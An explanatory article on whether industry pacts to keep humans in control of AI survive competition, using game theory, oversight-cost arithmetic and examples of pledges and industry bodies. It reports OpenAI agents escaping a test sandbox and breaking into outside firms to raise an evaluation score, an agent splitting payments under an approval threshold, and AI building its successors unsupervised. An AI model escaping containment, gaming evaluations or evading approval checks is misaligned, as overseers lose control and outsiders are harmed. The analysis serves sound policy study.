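# Whether industry agreements to keep humans in charge of AI can survive competition

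## What is an industry agreement to keep humans in charge?

An industry agreement to keep humans in charge of artificial intelligence is a commitment among companies or professionals to limit what AI systems do without a person's approval, or to slow the development of systems that people might be unable to control. It can be a pledge, a code of conduct, a technical standard, a contract, or just a custom that competitors follow.

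A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten short statements on AI published on 4 December 2026. King Charles had gathered technology leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, then hosted confidential talks. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) quotes the fifth principle as "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate".

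Firms need an agreement to keep humans in charge because a person who checks an AI system's work is slower than the system and draws a salary. A firm that drops this oversight while its rivals keep paying for it can undercut them, which economists call defection. Each firm therefore has a reason to break the agreement even though it also has a reason to want one.

### Human authority in a payments office

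Human authority is a person's real power to approve, refuse, correct or stop what an AI system does, with the time and information to use it. For example, a wholesaler might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or moving money, as well as answer questions. The wholesaler's agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and instructs the bank.

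People can control an AI agent that makes payments before, during and after its work. Any payment above $10,000 needs the treasurer's signature before it goes out. While the agent works, a clerk watches the queue and holds any item that looks odd or corrects an account number. Afterwards, the treasurer can cut off the agent's access to the bank and ask the bank to recall money already sent. Recalling money is often the weakest of these powers, because a bank may be unable to recover an instant transfer once the recipient has moved the funds. Approval beforehand matters more when an action is harder to undo.

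The words about time and information matter as much as the powers. Suppose the business grows until a clerk has to approve 400 payments an hour, or one every nine seconds. Oversight is then nominal, because a person still signs every payment but nobody checks them.

The wholesaler can also keep authority by narrowing what the agent can reach. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The payments agent has all three because it opens the firm's ledger, reads invoices from strangers and writes to the bank. For higher-risk uses, Meserole suggested that no single agent hold all three at once, but acknowledged that a narrower agent is less useful.

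### Limits on use and limits on development

The rules in the payments office govern a system already in use. An industry could adopt such rules jointly. For example, every bank could refuse large transfers from an AI agent unless a named person had approved them.

Other agreements concern the pace of work at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He expected that progress would still seem fast. Two months later he put forward principles for legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself among them.

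A slower research programme counts as keeping humans in charge because all three powers in the payments office depend on the system staying inside its limits. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. A rule that an agent must ask first gives little protection if the agent can get around it. The last dependable chance for a person to say no to such a system may come before anyone builds or releases it. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

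Speed could also weaken human oversight of AI research. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers would then have too little time to check the work, like the clerk with nine seconds per payment.

Still, one kind of limit can exist without the other. A developer might slow its research but keep selling agents that nobody monitors, or banks might require signatures while developers race. Pacing is also much harder to put into a rule, because an inspector can count signatures but has no obvious way to measure a model's lead over people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. In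 a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the company's phrase "evolving limits" and calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism has force as long as the companies decide when a limit changes, but a changeable limit can still bind them if someone else makes that decision.

### From loose policies to binding contracts

Restraint agreements differ mainly in who can hold a party to its word. The table runs from the loosest form to the tightest.

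| Form | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel company policies | Each company, for itself | That company alone | Bad publicity, if anyone notices |
| Joint public pledge | Companies together, often with a government or charity as host | The signatories, as a matter of honour | Criticism from the host, the press and other signatories |
| Industry body | Member firms, through a board | Members | At most, usually, loss of membership |
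| Technical standard | Engineers from many organisations | Whoever adopts it or sells to buyers who demand it | Lost certification or lost customers |
| Professional code | The profession's association or licensing body | Individual practitioners | Discipline, up to loss of the right to practise |
| Contract with penalties | The parties' lawyers | The parties | Damages, fines or a court order |

Company policies barely amount to an agreement. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* commits the company to the view that powerful systems must remain subject to human control, and rivals have published similar views, but none of them has any obligation to the others. A company can also revise its own policy. OpenAI's *Our principles* promises transparency about when, how and why the company's principles change, but leaves it free to change them.

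A company that breaks a joint pledge also breaks its word to named partners, and in the Dumfries House case a king was among the witnesses. But no one enforces the pledge. The Ditchley Foundation states that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found it unclear whether they bind anyone. LaCasse also notes that the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which major AI developers agreed with the White House in September 2026, has deadlines but no known penalty. The wording also leaves unclear which decisions are covered. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes humans as keeping responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. Most of what companies want to automate falls somewhere between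 a missile launch, which is clearly covered, and a stationery order, which clearly isn't.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the most established of the industry bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The FMF's *Our mission* describes a non-profit that is funded by members' fees, does not lobby and has a board of members' representatives, so the firms it might restrain also run it. Its tasks are to identify good safety practice, support standards, advance safety research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. It focuses mainly on large-scale harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

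To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a firm must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. The FMF defines these as models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. The FMF's *Membership* also requires published safety guidelines, three years of financial support, and evidence that the firm's safety reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a release. That last condition is the closest the FMF comes to requiring restraint, but each member decides when to hold back a release.

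In practice the FMF is mostly a way for its members to share information. They signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* says it covers flaws in models, threats from outsiders, and dangerous capabilities, including "model autonomy". Participation is voluntary. By April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the FMF to compare evidence that Chinese competitors were copying their models. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole, the FMF's director, as saying that members had not discussed how to counter the copying because they feared antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. The article adds that SpaceXAI and every smaller developer remain outside.

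Three of the members want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers police themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said it would launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. A Chinese-language summary by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the body plans to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and guide developers on how to carry out promises they have already made. That list includes no power to fine or expel,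 which FINRA has over brokers. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of openly downloadable models. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes set one up in response to public worry.

Technical standards reach further than membership bodies because a buyer can require a supplier to comply even if the supplier is not a member. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, reported 305 member organisations in October, less than a year after its launch. It names security and governance as priorities now that agents execute transactions. A standard could, in principle, specify how a payments agent requests approval and what the approver sees.

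Professional codes apply to individuals. An accountant who signs books that a machine prepared and nobody read can lose their licence, whatever their employer wanted. Contracts with penalties are stricter. Banks that join a card network such as Visa, for example, accept its rules and face fines for breaking them. Frontier developers could sign a similar contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreement to pause development once a model crosses a safety threshold as one possible form of cooperation, but leaves the structure of such an agreement to later work.

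### Is the handover inevitable?

One view is that none of these forms can last, because competition will erode any voluntary limit and people will hand decisions to AI one profitable step at a time, without anyone having chosen the result. Felstead quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party believes it would do better by defecting. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms described similar pressure in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which accepts that competition keeps any developer from slowing down alone. Axios also cites the money at stake, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI, and the fear of losing the lead to China.

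However, the petitioners do not conclude that the handover is inevitable, and they ask Washington to back an international framework that could slow everyone down together. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has likewise argued that AI laboratories cannot address the risks alone and has called for common safety standards.

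The opposing view is that industries and professions have often restrained themselves to their own disadvantage. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories waited until scientists agreed on safety rules the following year. American nuclear operators have accepted inspection by their own industry's institute since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what markets reward. But Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive proposes to slow the race, is currently winning it.

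Few people in this dispute deny that holding back alone puts a firm at a disadvantage. The disagreement is about what happens when firms hold back together, which depends on whether the parties can detect a breach and penalize it enough to outweigh the gain.

### Three ways to fail

A party can leave the agreement openly. For example, a bank might announce that from January its agents will pay any sum without a human signature, and explain why. The other banks then know that it has left, and can follow, protest or try to win it back.

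A hidden breach harms the remaining parties more than an open withdrawal does, because they continue to carry the burden of oversight without knowing that a competitor has dropped it. For example, a bank could keep its published rule that a human must approve payments of $10,000 or more, but let its AI agent split a $50,000 payment into six that each fall below the threshold. Similarly, a developer could delay a model's public release while using the model at full speed in its own laboratory.

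An agreement may also stay in force after its checks have stopped working. A clerk approves 400 payments an hour, too many to check, or a safety review that could delay a release never does, or a capability threshold rises each time a model comes near it. An auditor who only counts signatures will still find full compliance. Competition pushes firms towards this outcome more than towards withdrawing or lying, because a firm with ineffective checks saves most of the cost of oversight and keeps its reputation.

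## What does a firm gain by breaking the agreement?

A firm that breaks the agreement can undercut its rivals and may also build a technical lead. But it risks ending the agreement, because rivals who notice the breach will stop holding back too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the gain outweighs the risk. A small example with invented numbers illustrates how.

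### Two firms and a pact

Suppose two AI developers have made a restraint agreement. Every quarter, each firm decides whether to hold back or race. The table shows their quarterly profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

A earns more by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A earns 10 by racing instead of 6, and if B races, A earns 3 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both race and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept the pact. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the AI companies when it covered the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

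The firms meet every quarter, so B can respond to a breach. If they met only once, the agreement would fail. If the first breach ends the agreement for good, A gains 4 in the quarter when it races alone (10 instead of 6) and loses 3 in every later quarter (3 instead of 6).

Economists compare a gain now with losses later using a discount factor, d, the value today of a dollar that arrives next quarter. Losing 3 every quarter, starting with the next one, costs 3d/(1 − d) in today's money. Restraint holds if that cost is at least the 4 gained by breaking the agreement, which requires d to be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 3), or about 0.57.

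This threshold is low. A firm with a discount factor of 0.57 would value a dollar due in three months at 57 cents, and few companies are that impatient. At d = 0.95, which means the firm demands a return of about 23% a year, breaking the pact gains it 4 and loses it 57. The pact looks very safe on these numbers, so if real pacts are fragile, the example must be leaving something out.

### What weakens the pact

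One assumption in this calculation is that B discovers the breach within a quarter. If the breach stays hidden for k quarters, A collects the extra 4 each quarter before the losses begin, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.57. This means d must be at least 0.87 if the breach stays hidden for a year, and at least 0.93 if it stays hidden for two.

The threat to end the pact for good is also hard to believe, because racing hurts B as much as A and both would soon want to restore the pact. A shorter punishment can still work, though it is an awkward remedy because it starts the race the agreement is meant to prevent. At d = 0.95, two quarters of racing are enough to cancel the gain from a breach that B spots at once. If B needs a year to spot it, the punishment has to last two years.

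Breaking the agreement might also give a firm a lasting lead that punishment can't undo. Suppose the chance of this is w, and the lead is worth 10 a quarter from then on. The pact then holds only if d(1 − w) is at least 0.57, so at d = 0.95 it fails once w passes about 0.40. If detection also takes a year, it fails at about 0.30. In AI, slow detection probably makes a lasting lead more likely, because a developer that races undetected for longer has more time to get too far ahead to catch, especially if its models help build their successors.

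For the agreement to hold, the firms must also expect to keep competing with each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that firms play once, because regulation and lawsuits would come too late to matter. In the example, a 10% chance each quarter that the contest ends permanently lowers the effective discount factor from 0.95 to about 0.86. That is still high enough to sustain the agreement if B detects a breach immediately, but slightly too low if detection takes a year.

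Finally, the gain from breaking the agreement can grow. If racing alone pays 20 a quarter and the other profits stay the same, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.57 to 0.82, or to just over 0.95 with a year's delay. An agreement that was stable when AI agents handled invoices might not survive once they can run a whole department. A firm that expects its rival to leave when the gain is large enough also has a reason to leave first.

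### More firms in the race

Most industries have more than two competitors. In the textbook price cartel, n firms share a total profit equally. A member that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping to the agreed price pays only if d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.83 for six, the number of members in the Frontier Model Forum. Each new member reduces a firm's share of the cartel's profit but not the amount it can take by cheating. An AI developer could hardly capture the whole market in a quarter, so the exact figures don't carry over, but an agreement among AI developers is probably also harder to sustain with more members.

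In models built specifically for AI races, the number of competitors also matters, even when there is no agreement to break. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill, then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much each team minds losing to another, from 0 (it is indifferent to who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

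When skill varies over the same range as care and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the formula gives a 50% risk of disaster for two teams and 80% for five if enmity is 1. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that didn't need to take risks.

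Armstrong and his coauthors also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the risk. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams can see each other's skill, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners. These teams choose only once and can't punish anyone, so they learn only how close the race is. In the repeated game, firms can respond to what they learn, so finding out quickly what a rival is doing holds the pact together.

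In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They found that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. They also found that dividing the same total resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed.

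### Penalties for those who sign

Ending the pact is a crude punishment, and a fine might work better. In the two-firm example, a fine of more than 4 a quarter removes the profit a firm makes by racing alone. If only half of all breaches are detected, the fine has to exceed 8.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which developers choose whether to expose themselves to a penalty. Two developers race towards a large prize. Working unsafely is cheaper and, in the main example, 1.5 times as fast, but it carries a risk of losing everything. If that risk is above 78%, developers work safely of their own accord. If it is below 33%, working unsafely is better even for the group. Between those figures, developers work unsafely although they would do better together by working safely.

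Before the race, the two developers may promise each other to work safely, and a developer that breaks the promise suffers a penalty that slows it down. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whatever strategy has been earning most. In the lower part of the troublesome range of risk, the strategy that became dominant was to make the promise, keep it and punish partners who broke it. At higher risks, developers mostly worked safely without promising anything.

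This depended on punishment slowing the punisher less than the cheat. When it slowed both equally, some developers made the promise and broke it. Results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the partner, imposed the penalty. Penalizing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised anything, suppressed useful risk-taking when the danger was low, which is the paper's main argument for keeping the promise voluntary. The argument is weaker where the losses would fall on people outside the race, because the model counts only the developers' own losses.

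### When racing endangers the racer

The two-firm example has so far left out accidents. Suppose that racing by either firm creates a risk of a disaster that would hit both, and that each firm estimates its own expected loss at 5 per quarter. The table changes when we subtract 5 from each firm's payoff whenever one or both race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −4, 5 |
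| A races | 5, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now will too, without threats or fines, because racing alone would earn it 5 instead of 6. Any expected loss above 4 has this effect. But if B races, the danger exists anyway, and A loses less by racing too (−2 instead of −4). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, and who go after rabbits instead when they doubt one another.

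Neither firm is now tempted to break the agreement if it believes the other will keep it, so the difficulty is trust. With an expected loss of 5, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 67% likely to do the same. With an expected loss of 7, 40% is enough. Askell and colleagues generalized this comparison and derived five conditions for cooperation. Firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, if they gain a lot from joint restraint, if a firm that holds back alone loses little, if a firm that races alone gains little, and if a race would be bad for everyone.

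A firm's incentive to race depends on who pays for the accident. If the loss fell only on the firm that raced, for example through a lawsuit, then when B raced, A would earn −2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A would hold back whatever B did, and the firms wouldn't need a pact. If the loss fell on customers or bystanders, the firms' profits would be those in the original table, and the prisoner's dilemma would remain. Askell and colleagues add that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes, because it can't lose more than it can pay.

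*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a stag hunt. It assumes that two sides could each build superintelligence, that they have even odds of winning if both try, and that only the winner's system matters. If disaster is r times as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must exceed 1/(1 + r). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how much a side would hate to lose the race.

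The weak point is r, because its value depends on who is deciding. One reader objected in the comments that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think winning is worth almost any risk. Such a leader would find restraint attractive only if the chance of disaster were much higher.

### Pacing for profit

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In the model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

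The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between these boundaries, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

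In the middle range, the game resembles a stag hunt. At a risk of 0.9, two firms that start level each get a payoff of 0.40 if they pace together and 0.34 if they race together. But a leader whose rival will never slow down gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. That small difference is enough to keep a profit-maximizing firm racing.

In the two-firm example, both firms wanted the pact because joint restraint paid 6 and a joint race paid 3. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, progress by both firms raises both firms' profits, and when the risk is low they earn more by racing together than by pacing together. No threat or monitoring can save the agreement in that case, because neither firm wants it. The public might still want it, since the model leaves out any harm from a disaster beyond the end of the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about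 the wider damage would find pacing easier to sustain.

They then assume that firms can hide their newest models until release. The delay before rivals learn of a new model is much like the k quarters in the worked example. In part of the range where pacing is possible, it survives only if this delay is short enough. When the risk is high, pacing can survive any delay. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer, could help by telling rivals about progress before release.

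*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, examines trust between firms. In its model, stopping is irreversible, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that no firm wants to abandon on its own) ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, firms can either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever.

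The necessary trust can be small. With the paper's illustrative figures, and an average wait of two time units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the formulas put the medium range between about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is sensible. These percentages are low because racing forever destroys nearly 90% of what the firms could have earned by stopping together. Faster news doesn't always help. It makes stopping first more rewarding, because a sensible rival follows sooner, but it also gives each firm more reason to keep going until it has seen the other one stop.

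### Which game are AI firms in?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers as a sign that firms want to slow down if their rivals do, just as players in a stag hunt want to cooperate if the others do.

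The remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because players in that game also prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing. The two games differ in what a firm would do once its rivals had actually stopped, and an answer given at a conference isn't enough to establish that.

Stated beliefs about danger are somewhat better evidence. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Anyone who believes that, and thinks disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, has no reason to race against a rival who has stopped. Accidents have also begun to hurt the developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. But a pause is a small loss compared with a lasting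 lead, so such losses alone wouldn't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The gain probably differs between the two kinds of agreement. An agreement to slow AI development is at least plausibly a stag hunt, because the feared accident would harm the firm that caused it. Ordinary oversight, such as having a bank clerk check an AI agent's payments, looks like a prisoner's dilemma. A typical mistake costs a modest sum, often borne by a supplier or customer, while a bank that drops the check saves the clerk's salary every quarter. Banks would therefore need penalties to keep their agreement, while developers might mainly need a way to reassure each other.

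Even for pacing, the firms would have to agree about the danger, because one confident sceptic near the front is enough to make cooperation fail in a stag hunt. Suppose A expects to lose 5 a quarter from a race but B, more sceptical, expects to lose only 1. B believes it would earn 9 by racing alone and only 6 by holding back, so it races. A expects this and races too, although it regards the result as terrible.

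It is also disputed whether racing benefits the racer at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best move whatever the other side does, but argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and forget that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The second point has some experimental support.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move a step and a half. Unsafe moves also gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

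Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that a person's general attitude to risk would matter. But players were about as reckless at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict how safely they played. The odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high when the opponent had made one in the round before. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for these two patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again.

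The players had no agreement to keep or break, and none was running a company. Still, the result suggests that one visible breach could quickly lead to others, and that the second-place firm may be harder to hold to an agreement than the leader. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put advanced language models through the same race and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people do.

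### Firms that never signed

In the two-firm example, an outsider that hasn't joined the agreement can keep racing and take profit from both firms while they hold back. Suppose it takes m from each of them every quarter, and that they could win this back by racing. The minimum discount factor then rises to (4 + m)/7, which is 0.71 if m is 1 and 0.86 if m is 2. Once m reaches 3, holding back earns no more than an open race, so the agreement is pointless. The outsider can undermine the agreement without overtaking either firm if it reduces the profit from restraint enough that the members begin to doubt each other.

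Han and colleagues found that in races between two developers, one that refused to promise safety gained little, even though it faced no penalty, because a developer that had offered the promise would race against it. In a market with several firms, this response is much harder to target. The members of a pact can't speed up against an outsider without also speeding up against each other, so a single outsider might undo the restraint of all the rest.

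How much an outsider matters for pacing depends on how far behind it is. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced firm creates the risk of disaster, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up. If the members are a year ahead of an outsider that develops as fast as they normally would, they can stop completely for a year, or run at half speed for two, before it draws level. A follower that depends on copying the leaders' models would presumably slow down as well, which would give the members more time. But the leading firm gives up its advantage, because when Fudenberg and Koh's firms start out uneven and settle into pacing, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up.

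A technical lead gives less protection when an agreement governs how AI is used. A payments company outside the pact doesn't need the best model to undercut banks that still employ clerks. It might need only an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't switch the model off or require a person to approve its actions. Axios describes such models as closing the gap and pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. An agreement meant to cover them has to bind the banks and other businesses that use AI, because binding the developers would be too late.

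Chinese developers are the outsiders American companies mention most. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the superpowers. A pact among American firms could slow only the race among companies, and fear of losing the race with China gives each member a respectable excuse to leave.

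Yet the stag hunt argument applies to Chinese laboratories too. If they would also suffer in a disaster, and believe it, they have a reason to hold back as long as others do. The LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but its author is unsure what to make of that. For an American developer deciding whether to slow down, a speech is weak evidence of what a Chinese laboratory would do.

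## How much does it cost to keep a person in control?

The two-firm example used invented profits. In a real business, a firm that drops human control gains mostly by avoiding the oversight cost, which is the speed, money or quality it gives up by keeping people in control of a task that AI could do alone. If that cost is a few per cent of output, a modest penalty might be enough to keep firms in an agreement, but the penalty would have to be enormous if removing the person multiplies output by six.

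The best measurements come from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions AI agents took through Anthropic's public developer interface. But programmers can undo most mistakes, so these measurements may not apply in a bank or a hospital.

### What the firm pays and what it gets

The biggest drawback of requiring human approval is often the delay. An agent can finish in minutes and then sit idle for an hour because the person who has to approve its work is in a meeting. The firm also pays that person's wages, and the work gets worse whenever the person overrules a system that was right.

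In return, the reviewer catches some mistakes. Suppose a review takes five minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, and so costs $5. If 1% of tasks contain a harmful mistake and the reviewer catches half of those, reviewing pays for itself once the average harmful mistake costs more than $1,000, leaving delay aside. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 2% of the good work, at a cost of $100 each time, this break-even point rises to about $1,400. If the reviewer is also inattentive and catches only one harmful mistake in seven, it rises to about $4,900.

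Keeping a person in control may also help a firm avoid liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, so avoiding claims of that size would not pay for many reviewers. Keeping customers' trust may be worth more, but its value is much harder to estimate.

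One way to measure the burden of keeping a person in control is to count how often an agent stops to ask for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes recording the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approval requests per task. An agent that completes most tasks at k = 0 takes little work to supervise. But the measure assumes that the person would approve every request, so it doesn't account for the value of being able to refuse one.

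### An agent that waits 50 minutes

Suppose a firm's agent completes a task in 10 minutes and then waits 50 minutes for someone to approve it. If it can't start another task in the meantime, it finishes one task an hour instead of the six it would finish without approval.

The firm could instead ask for approval of a random 5% of tasks. The average task would then take 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12.5 minutes, and the agent would finish 4.8 tasks an hour.

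Or it could ask for approval only when a task includes something irreversible. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions occur at random and a task consists of 13 actions, about 10% of tasks will include at least one. The average task then takes 15 minutes.

| What needs approval | Minutes per task | Tasks per hour | What a person can prevent |
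|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 1 | Any mistake the reviewer notices |
| A random 5% of tasks | 12.5 | 4.8 | At most about one mistake in 20 |
| Tasks with an irreversible action (10%) | 15 | 4 | Irreversible mistakes the reviewer notices |
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | Nothing in advance |

Random sampling is almost as fast as no approval at all, but it gives a person very little power over any particular task. It is more useful for learning how well the agent performs. A reviewer who checks 50 of 1,000 tasks and recognizes every fault is almost certain to find a fault that affects a tenth of them, but has only about a 40% chance of finding one that affects a hundredth. For this purpose, the firm might as well check the sample after the tasks are done and avoid the wait for approval.

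Requiring a person to approve only irreversible actions is slightly slower but preserves much more human authority, because people can correct the other actions later. This depends on somebody noticing mistakes in time and on who decides which actions count as irreversible, since a firm in a hurry can shorten the list. The rule saves little time when nearly every action is irreversible. The wholesaler's payments agent mostly sends money that the bank may be unable to recover, so the clerk would still have to approve almost every task unless the firm also exempted small payments.

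Most of the 50 minutes is probably spent in the queue. If a review takes five minutes on average, one person can handle 12 an hour. When tasks arrive at random, the average delay, including the review, is 60/(12 − a) minutes by a standard queueing formula, where a is the number of tasks that arrive each hour. A 50-minute delay means 10.8 tasks arrive an hour, which keeps the reviewer busy 90% of the time. At six arrivals an hour, the delay falls to 10 minutes. If only a tenth of tasks need approval and each of those waits 10 minutes, the agent completes nearly 5.5 tasks an hour, about 9% fewer than with no approval.

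The firm could also let its agents start new tasks while they wait, which would recover the lost output without removing any approvals. The reviewer's speed would then limit output. One person who has to approve everything can support 12 tasks an hour, however many agents the firm runs. If only a tenth of tasks need approval, the same person can support 120 an hour.

### How often people say yes

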